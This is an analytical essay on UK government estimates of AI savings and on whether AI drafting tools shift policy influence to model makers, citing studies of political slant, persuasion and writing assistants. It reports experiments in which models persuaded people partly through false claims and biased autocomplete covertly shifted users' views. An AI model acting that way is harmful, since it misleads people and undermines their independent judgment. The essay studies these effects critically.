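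The framework puts the £1.1 billion at 5.3% of salary spending, which implies a total salary bill of about £21 billion. The full £6.3 billion is therefore about 30% of salaries, or two and a quarter hours of everyone's working day. Civil servants in the Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day, roughly a fifth of that. GDS derived its estimate from job descriptions rather than by observing people at work, though a gain of this size is not absurd with today's models.

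The framework also mistakenly equates the £5.2 billion of productivity gains with 5.2 million working hours, which would value each hour at £1,000. At £30 an hour, the gain would be about 170 million hours.

For the wider public sector, the framework cites an earlier GDS estimate of £23.7 billion a year from AI and automation: £13.6 billion in health, £7.5 billion in education and £2.6 billion in policing. Adding the Civil Service brings the total to £30 billion. This total is £6 billion less than the figure in the 2025 estimate, but it leaves out councils, so both could be right.

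### The Tony Blair Institute's earlier estimates

In May 2024, before Labour took office, the Tony Blair Institute and Faculty, an AI company, estimated that AI could save the government up to £200 billion over five years, or an average of up to £40 billion a year (Tony Blair Institute, *AI could save government £200 billion over five years*, 2024).

The Tony Blair Institute's next estimate, in July, was lower. *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* calculates that AI could save about a fifth of public sector staff time. This would save a net £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the next, but only if the government chose to "bank these time savings" by shrinking the workforce. Dunton (2024) reported in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* that this would mean 1.15 million fewer jobs over two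 parliaments.

The institute's £34 billion is a cashable saving after costs, while the government's £36 billion mixes budget cuts with freed time, so the two figures are not directly comparable despite being close. Dividing £34 billion by 1.15 million gives about £30,000 a job, so it is fairly clear that the money would come from cutting those jobs. Voters can weigh the institute's saving against the number of jobs lost, but the government's estimate came with no such number.

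The institute's method drew more criticism than its arithmetic. In *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, 404 Media objected that the prediction rested largely on GPT-4's own output. The institute had used GPT-4 to help judge whether AI could do various public sector tasks, and concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40% of them.

The headline is too harsh on the method. Nobody can test AI on every public sector task, and a human panel working from the same descriptions would also have been guessing. But a description such as "respond to complaints from tenants" leaves out most of what makes the job difficult, and neither a model nor a panel can supply the missing details. GDS used much the same approach for its Civil Service estimate. The sensible next step would be to pick a hundred of the tasks at random and have people do them with and without a current AI model.

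The estimate was also based on what AI could do in 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* includes a second scenario in which AI keeps improving and saves a further 1% of staff time each year. In that scenario, net savings reach 1.9% of GDP a year by 2050. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so the estimate probably understates what it can now do. But public bodies may not reorganise fast enough to use it, and better models solve only part of that problem.

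### Why the Treasury left it out

In March 2025 the chancellor expected to meet her main borrowing rule with about £10 billion to spare. If the Treasury had treated just a quarter of the £45 billion as money it was going to have, that margin would have more than doubled.

In April a peer asked whether the figure was in the Spring Statement or in the forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that judges how policies will affect the public finances. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, didn't answer yes or no. He called the figure a "long-term potential" benefit and said that such judgments were for the OBR, according to Parallel Parliament. The forecast is very unlikely to have included it.

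An MP then asked why the £45 billion was missing from the June Spending Review. Darren Jones, the minister in charge, replied that it was a long-term estimate and that all departments would make savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028-29 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). The government aims for those efficiencies to reach £14 billion a year by 2028-29, less than a third of the £45 billion. When another MP asked for details in January 2026, the Treasury could point to a published breakdown, according to Parallel Parliament.

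The planned 16% cut in administration budgets is smaller still. The UK government's *Move fast, fix things* (2026) puts it at over £2 billion a year by 2030. Departments can't spend money that the Treasury has taken out of their budgets, so this saving will be much easier to confirm than any part of the £45 billion.

The Treasury was right to leave the figure out, because a department can't budget for nurses' pay in 2028 using a benefit that has no date. Other parts of the government continued to use the figure much less carefully. In June 2025, the press release about the Copilot trial, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, described a push to "achieve £45 billion in savings" without mentioning that some of this was staff time or that it might take decades.

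### The committee's verdict

In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* listed hype as one of four barriers to digital reform and gave the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" as its example. In the committee's view, such projections make the government's arguments less credible, "confuse and demoralise civil servants", and encourage people to believe that the government will reward over-optimism rather than honesty and achievement.

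The last point seems the most important. Suppose an official can save £2 million by fixing a form that thousands of people fill in wrongly. That looks trivial next to £45 billion, and a colleague who promises £500 million from AI on a slide will probably get the meeting with the minister. An official who wants funding next year will learn to claim bigger savings.

In the figure's defence, a big number can get ministers to pay attention to dull subjects such as old computer systems, and the Spending Review did promise more investment in digital services. Peter Kyle, technology secretary when the estimate came out, called it a "jackpot" for the public sector "if we get technology adoption right", so he did make the gain conditional. But the government could have used examples and smaller, better-supported figures to make the case for replacing old systems.

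The committee also found that the government doesn't have adequate data on what it spends on digital technology. The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on this technology, but Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State told the committee that the spending is "not particularly comprehensively mapped". He said officials have occasionally tried to map it, but the work was so slow that they didn't want to repeat it every year.

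In its response, which the committee discussed publicly in October, the government said its financial systems don't allow it to publish annual digital spending figures for each department and public body (UK Parliament, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026). It said it would consider how to improve this "over time". Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said there was "no shortage of hype" about technology cutting costs, but that ministers couldn't show where the money was going.

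Without those figures, nobody can check a claim about net savings. A department might report that automation saved it £300 million in a year when its spending on software, contractors and security rose by £350 million. Individual services have the same gap. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines value for money, found that departments are neither required nor given enough incentive to work out what each service costs in enough detail to make it more efficient (UK Parliament's *Government services*). A team can't work out how much AI saved if it doesn't know what the service cost before.

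### What 26 minutes a day would be worth

The press release on the Copilot trial mentioned the saving of 26 minutes a day alongside the £45 billion. This calculation is only an illustration of how much of the £45 billion that saving could supply, and generously assumes that every civil servant saves the full 26 minutes.

The Civil Service had the equivalent of 524,000 full-time staff in March 2026, according to Markson (2026), in *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000*. UK government statistics put the median salary at £35,680 a year earlier. Adding 40% for the employer's pension contributions and national insurance, which is an assumption, brings the cost of each person to about £50,000. With a working day of seven and a half hours, or 450 minutes:

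524,000 × £50,000 = £26.2 billion

26 ÷ 450 = 5.8% of the day

5.8% of £26.2 billion = about £1.5 billion a year

That is about 3% of £45 billion. Using the £21 billion salary bill implied by the benefits framework instead of the median salary raises the result to only £1.7 billion.

The value falls if people save less time. The Department for Work and Pensions' trial found a saving of 19 minutes a day, although it measured something slightly different. Saving 26 minutes every working day would add up to more than two hours a week, but in the Civil Service's staff survey in autumn 2025, only a quarter of respondents said that AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*).

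| Assumption | Value a year | Share of £45 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves 26 minutes a day | £1.5 billion | 3.4% |
| Everyone saves 19 minutes a day | £1.1 billion | 2.5% |
| A quarter of staff save exactly one hour a week and the rest save nothing | £0.2 billion | 0.4% |

The last row is a minimum, since some of that quarter will have saved much more than an hour and others half an hour.

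On these assumptions, employing the entire Civil Service costs £26 billion a year, so cutting every job in it would not save £45 billion. Most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere, above all the NHS and schools, where the evidence from civil servants using Copilot is least relevant.

Copilot could still be well worth buying. If a licence costs £250 a year, giving one to each of the 558,000 civil servants, including part-timers, would cost about £140 million. An official who costs £50,000 a year would have to save only two or three minutes a day for the time to be worth more than the licence. But the department pays for the licence in cash and gets back time, so its spending goes up at first.

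### Why freed time is not a budget cut

If each person saves 26 minutes a day, 17 or 18 people together free up enough time for one full-time job. That time comes in small pieces, such as a few minutes on an email or ten on a meeting note. To turn it into a cash saving, a manager has to remove a post and share its work among everyone else, who must be able to do that work in the short periods they have freed up. If one of the 18 handles the legal side of a grant scheme, the others can't simply take over that work.

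Saving 26 minutes a day per person across the Civil Service would free up time equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. If ministers could cut that many posts without losing anything they needed, they would save up to £1.5 billion a year, less redundancy payments. Even if the 26-minute figure is accurate, the time saved doesn't reduce spending unless they cut posts.

In March 2026, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, wrote to the Cabinet Office's most senior official to ask how the government had calculated its "curiously specific" figure of 26 minutes (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). But he thought it more important to know how saved time would turn into benefits, and whether those would outweigh the costs of licences, training, maintenance and security.

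New work can also use up the time saved. Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government told Politico that there is often "some kind of rebound effect", in which saving effort creates new demand. A minister who knows that a briefing takes an hour instead of a morning may well ask for three. The extra briefings might be useful, but the department will need as many people as before.

Savings are easier to turn into cash when AI takes over a whole job instead of a small part of many jobs. The benefits framework treats staff cuts as appropriate "in extreme cases", such as when a chatbot allows a call centre to close. It also describes an AI system at Citizens Advice Scotland that cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000. The advisers moved from the contact centre to frontline work, so the charity got more advice for its money, but its wage bill may not have fallen by anywhere near £470,000.

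The same will probably be true of much of the £13.6 billion that GDS hopes to gain in health. If AI saves a doctor an hour of typing, a hospital with a long waiting list will want the doctor to see more patients for the same pay, so patients benefit but the hospital's budget doesn't change.

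## Whether AI drafting shifts power to the makers of the models

Dunn calls the British state's use of AI "a matter of sovereignty". Even if every AI-assisted briefing and clause were accurate and lawful, he would still worry about who had influenced it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Officials, advisers and MPs draft and read with the same few models.
2. Foreign companies, mostly American, make those models.
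3. The models can carry the political leanings of the people who control them.
4. People tend to accept what the models write, because companies build them to be convincing.
5. So influence over British policy passes to whoever shapes the models.

A model can change a particular policy in this way only if it leans one way on that subject, the leaning gets into the draft, and everyone who reads the draft lets it through. Dunn gives no example of a British policy that changed this way. He asked almost everyone he interviewed whether the worry was paranoid, and even the keenest supporters of AI thought it was a reasonable argument. The argument is reasonable, but that doesn't show how often such changes happen.

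### The same few models

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate AI use in the public sector, largely because individual workers took them up. In Britain, departments have bought Copilot in bulk, and the Treasury's own tool runs on Claude and ChatGPT.

Departments can choose between models, as Redbox users could, but the choice may offer less variety than the number of companies suggests. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a policy questionnaire that Swiss election candidates also answer. Agreement between leading models from 19 families averaged 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between politicians from the same party. The country a model came from didn't predict its answers.

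*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) similarly reports that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered two surveys of values more like American people than like Chinese people.

This weakens both the reply about choice and Dunn's conclusion. If rival companies in rival countries produce models with much the same views, those views probably come mostly from shared training text and similar methods. Britain could still import somebody else's assumptions, but it is harder to say that any company gains power from assumptions its competitors' models share.

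### Dependence on suppliers

A supplier can have power over a customer even if it has no influence on what the customer's documents say. In its June 2026 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned about vendor lock-in, where switching supplier is so costly that a customer stays even on bad terms. It said the public sector depends on a few large providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this. It also called dependence on overseas providers a weakness that adversaries could exploit.

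The committee was most concerned about Palantir, an American data company with a seven-year NHS contract reportedly worth £330 million. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*, the committee wanted the government to use a break clause in 2027 and either build a replacement or buy one from a British firm. Microsoft matters more for drafting, though. In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem*, Bill McCluggage, a former government director of IT strategy, argues that the bigger issue is the Microsoft software on every civil servant's desktop.

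In October the government agreed to develop a strategy to end lock-in, according to UK Parliament. The strategy is meant to build the government's internal capacity and increase its use of open standards, which make it easier to move documents and data between systems. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, welcomed this but also wanted ministers to reduce their dependence on a few large American firms.

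Open standards would help a department leave Microsoft, but they wouldn't change how the next company's model words a briefing. Buying from British firms might not change the wording either. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026) notes that the committee's report mentions a suggestion to reserve a growing share of non-defence AI spending for UK-owned firms. Britain has no leading model of its own, so many of those firms would probably sell tools that run on American or Chinese models.

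Running an openly available model on the government's own computers would help more, as New Zealand's drafting office did with its prototype. The maker couldn't withdraw or change the model, and officials could test it for slant knowing that it would stay the same. But it would keep any slant it had when officials downloaded it.

The UK risks losing access to AI models because foreign governments can put pressure on suppliers. Dunn reports that the Trump administration declared Anthropic, which makes Claude, a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted its demands. A dispute like that could in principle disrupt a tool that British Treasury officials use. This part of the sovereignty argument is well supported, and it doesn't depend on Claude having a political leaning.

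### Political leanings in current models

Makers can give their models political instructions. Dunn cites an instruction telling Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to avoid "woke" answers. Chinese law requires AI products to uphold "core socialist values".

Some of his other examples are weaker. In January 2026, a Wired reporter got an answer from ChatGPT that the United States had not invaded Venezuela, hours after American forces had gone in. The error probably arose only because the model lacked current news. He also cites a study by researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, who asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. They found that nearly a fifth of the answers referred to Russian state media or sources linked to Russian intelligence. That is worrying, but it points to influence by people who publish propaganda online, not by the companies that make the chatbots.

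The evidence on slant is more complicated. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models before Sweden's September election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and policy briefs, and collected about 148,000 responses in Swedish. Another model graded how far each response supported or opposed the proposal.

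None of the six models had a clear preference for a party. ChatGPT mostly wrote balanced text, while Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled each other. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored 1.2 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), while the other five averaged about zero. A department that used Grok to draft a paper on that question could well get a different paper than if it had used one of the other models.

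The models also mostly followed instructions. When the researchers asked for text against a proposal, the models produced it at least 97% of the time, compared with 83% to 93% for text in favour. An official who already knows what the minister wants to argue will therefore usually get that argument, whoever made the model. A model's leaning can matter more when the official asks an open question, such as how to reduce accidents at work.

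Without an instruction to support or oppose a proposal, Grok wrote purely supportive text most of the time on 50 of the 107 proposals, and DeepSeek did on 38. No model mostly opposed any of them. The wording of the proposals may explain part of this, but the results still suggest a different danger from the one Dunn describes. If an official asks for a paper on making large employers publish their accident figures, the model may just argue for it. That would strengthen the department's existing plans and give power to the department rather than to the model's maker.

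Slant also depends on the task. When Barmettler put 48 real Swiss referendums to the leading models, the left-of-centre pattern from the questionnaire disappeared, and most models agreed most closely with centrist parties. Mistral, from the French company that Dunn cites as an example of national independence, voted no on 40 of the 48, about as often on progressive proposals as on conservative ones. Yet in the Swedish writing tasks, there was no proposal that the same version of Mistral mostly opposed. So nobody can tell from a model's answers to a political quiz, or even from its votes, how it will draft a British submission.

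*Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's slant towards the Chinese state was strongest in Simplified Chinese and nearly absent in English. That is reassuring for Whitehall, but a later version could behave differently. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites research from the same year that traced much of models' geopolitical bias to post-training, a stage in which a company adjusts how a finished model answers and which it can redo at any time.

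The makers of AI models can bias them towards particular views, and some models are biased on some subjects. But there is no good evidence that the models British officials use consistently favour their makers' politics.

### How well chatbots persuade people

Dunn supports the fourth step with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Several of the researchers work at the government's AI Security Institute.

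Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, chatted with one of 19 models, then rated their agreement again. The researchers had instructed the model which position to argue for. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

| Conversation with | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
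|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |
| The most persuasive combination of model and methods (estimate) | 15.9 |
| The same, for people who disagreed at first (estimate) | 26.5 |

These effects are large for a nine-minute chat, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes later experiments in which conversations with a model also made people more likely to sign real British petitions.

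The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are thought to be the same size and differ mainly in post-training. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from training a model with a hundred times more computing power. This supports Dunn's point that makers' choices matter. But the researchers also made a small, openly available model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having software pick the best of at least 12 possible replies each time, a method a campaign group could also use.

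The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false. Of their factual claims, 81% were rated accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Dunn gives two possible explanations: models learn that false claims persuade better, or they run out of true ones. The second fits the experiments better, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

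An official writing with Copilot is in a very different position from the participants in the experiments. The models in the experiments were instructed to change participants' minds, whereas Copilot is instructed by the official. The participants were members of the public discussing issues they may have thought little about. The official may have worked on the subject for years, has colleagues who will read the draft, and isn't reporting a personal opinion.

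A minister who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is more like the participants, though the chatbot would normally have no instruction to argue for one side. Chatbots could also shift power from officials to ministers, which Dunn says less about. A former senior civil servant told him that ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials", who had a monopoly on advice. A minister who can get a second opinion from a model is less dependent on officials, though she may come to rely more on the model.

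A minister who only reads a briefing does not converse with the model. In the experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, so the message alone moved people by about seven points. Larger models may not write much more persuasive messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found sharply diminishing returns from size.

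But a model can affect a policy without persuading anybody. If it drafts a threshold of 250 staff and nobody questions the number, that threshold can become law without anyone having changed their mind. The persuasion experiments can't measure how often that happens, but experiments on writing come closer.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues studied 2,582 people who wrote about social issues, including the death penalty and standardised testing, while an AI assistant suggested how to continue. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side, and in a survey afterwards participants' views had moved towards that side, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* The study was published in Science Advances in March 2026.

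PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. That is nearly an eighth of the distance from 1 to 5, roughly as large as the effect of the persuasive conversations. Mor Naaman of Cornell called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

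*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which politically biased models changed both people's opinions and how they allocated resources. Allocating resources is closer to government work than giving an opinion on the death penalty. The paper also mentions a German study in which students used an AI assistant with no measurable gender bias and showed none in their writing. So the risk depends on the assistant being biased.

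These experiments show that a slanted assistant can shift a writer's views even when the writer doesn't adopt its words. They don't show that ordinary Copilot is slanted enough to do this, or that the effect is as strong on specialists who write about the same policy every day.

### Human review and Parliament

Ministers usually reply that a person checks everything. How much this helps depends on how much people change the draft. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about their political opinions. A model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their view.

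Writers edited the model's version only 23% of the time, and mostly lightly. On a 100-point scale, raters who didn't know how the paragraphs had been written judged the AI-assisted writers to be 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. The distortions were smaller but still present when the model had only rewritten a writer's own paragraph. Neither warning writers about the distortions nor telling the model to preserve the writer's position made a reliable difference.

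Extra confidence could matter a lot in advice to a minister, who may be more likely to question "The evidence suggests that 250 is about right" than "250 is the right threshold". But Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek mostly distorted the writing in the same directions, so the distortions don't seem to reflect any one company's politics.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this took extra effort or if they already liked AI. Officials do a fairly similar job when they check the themes that Consult assigns to thousands of replies.

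Professionals with more at stake may be more careful. The best test of this is *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a randomised experiment that gave scientists reviewing papers for ICML, a large machine learning conference, either a strict or a permissive policy on LLMs. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), the policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence.

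The experiment's result is mildly reassuring, but 22.5% of the survey respondents under the strict policy used an LLM anyway, so it is better evidence about the effect of rules than about the effect of AI. It also suggests that written guidance may not be enough to control how a department's staff use these tools.

More people normally read a government draft than review a conference paper. A departmental lawyer, a policy lead and parliamentary counsel may all read a clause, and any of them could question the 250-staff threshold. But if they all use the same model to check it, they may all miss the same problem.

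The makers of AI models have no formal power over British law, because Parliament can amend or reject a bill and a later Parliament can repeal the resulting Act. This check is strong for the text of an Act. It is weaker for statutory instruments, which MPs can't normally amend, and weakest for advice, because MPs may never hear of an option that a model left out.

### "Writing is thinking"

Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, raised a separate objection when Dunn interviewed her. "Writing is thinking," she said. "Reading is thinking." A court case decades from now might depend on one word in an Act, so she wants somebody to have chosen that word with great care. Her objection would apply even to a perfectly neutral model made in Britain, because it concerns the thinking that officials stop doing when they hand over the writing.

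There is some evidence that AI drafting shifts power to the makers of the models. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with an opinionated assistant, and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. The writers often started judging the assistant's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas. Topics from the suggestions then turned up in their essays, even after the researchers allowed for text the writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

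The assistant in that study ran on GPT-3, an old model, and interrupted people when they paused for about two seconds. An official who writes a draft and then asks Copilot for comments has already done much of the thinking. In *Generative AI rollout in government*, Sturdy and Dobson, former senior civil servants who train policymakers, similarly recommend thinking first and using AI second.

Even that order doesn't make a model's edits safe. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion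 that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.

The models in that test were small and cheap, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make this mistake much less often. But an official who asks for a grammar check is unlikely to reread every sentence for its meaning.

In another part of the study, people who relied heavily on an LLM to write an essay about money and happiness were far more likely to end up neutral on the question. Participants chose how much to use the LLM, so the heavy users may have cared less about the subject to begin with. In the British experiment, by contrast, AI made people sound more extreme. Together, the results suggest that a model can change what a text argues, but not that it pushes everyone towards its maker's opinion.

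Simon Case, the former cabinet secretary, saw no reason to resist a technology that could "save vast amounts of time" on legislation. His argument is stronger than Dunn acknowledges. Ministers relied on other people to write their bills long before AI, and nobody thinks this stops them from deliberating. If a model finds the cross-references, counsel has more time to argue with the department about agency workers.

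But counsel works through the policy while drafting. If counsel or an official hands the writing to a model and skims the result, it is possible that nobody works through the policy. Case's argument holds if people spend the saved time on the hard questions, but the government's trials of Copilot didn't measure whether they did.

### What the government could test

Most of the evidence on slant and over-reliance comes from students, scientists and members of the public. The European Commission has studied civil servants through interviews and case studies, and found concerns about over-reliance, loss of skills and the widespread use of outside commercial tools. Interviews can show that officials are worried, but not whether a model changed their advice. The British government's published trials mostly measured time, satisfaction and accuracy, and none compared officials' recommendations with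 and without AI.

The government could test this fairly cheaply by giving 200 policy officials the same file on workplace accidents and asking each for a one-page recommendation. A quarter would write without AI, and the others would each use one of three models from different companies. Readers who didn't know how each paper was written would record the threshold it recommended, the options it left out and how certain it sounded.

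If the recommendations differed from one model to another, that would be the first direct support for Dunn's argument. If the three AI groups made similar recommendations but the officials who wrote alone made different ones, the problem would be either the one Bender describes or a bias the models share, and changing supplier wouldn't fix it. If all four groups recommended much the same things, it would probably mean that experienced officials are harder to sway than the people in the experiments.

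The government could also test the models without involving officials. *IssueBench* (2025), the method behind the Swedish study, combines thousands of real writing requests with hundreds of political issues. A British version could use ministerial submissions and consultation summaries instead of essays and speeches. Departments could repeat the test whenever a supplier updated its model, since an update can change the model's leanings without the government requesting it.
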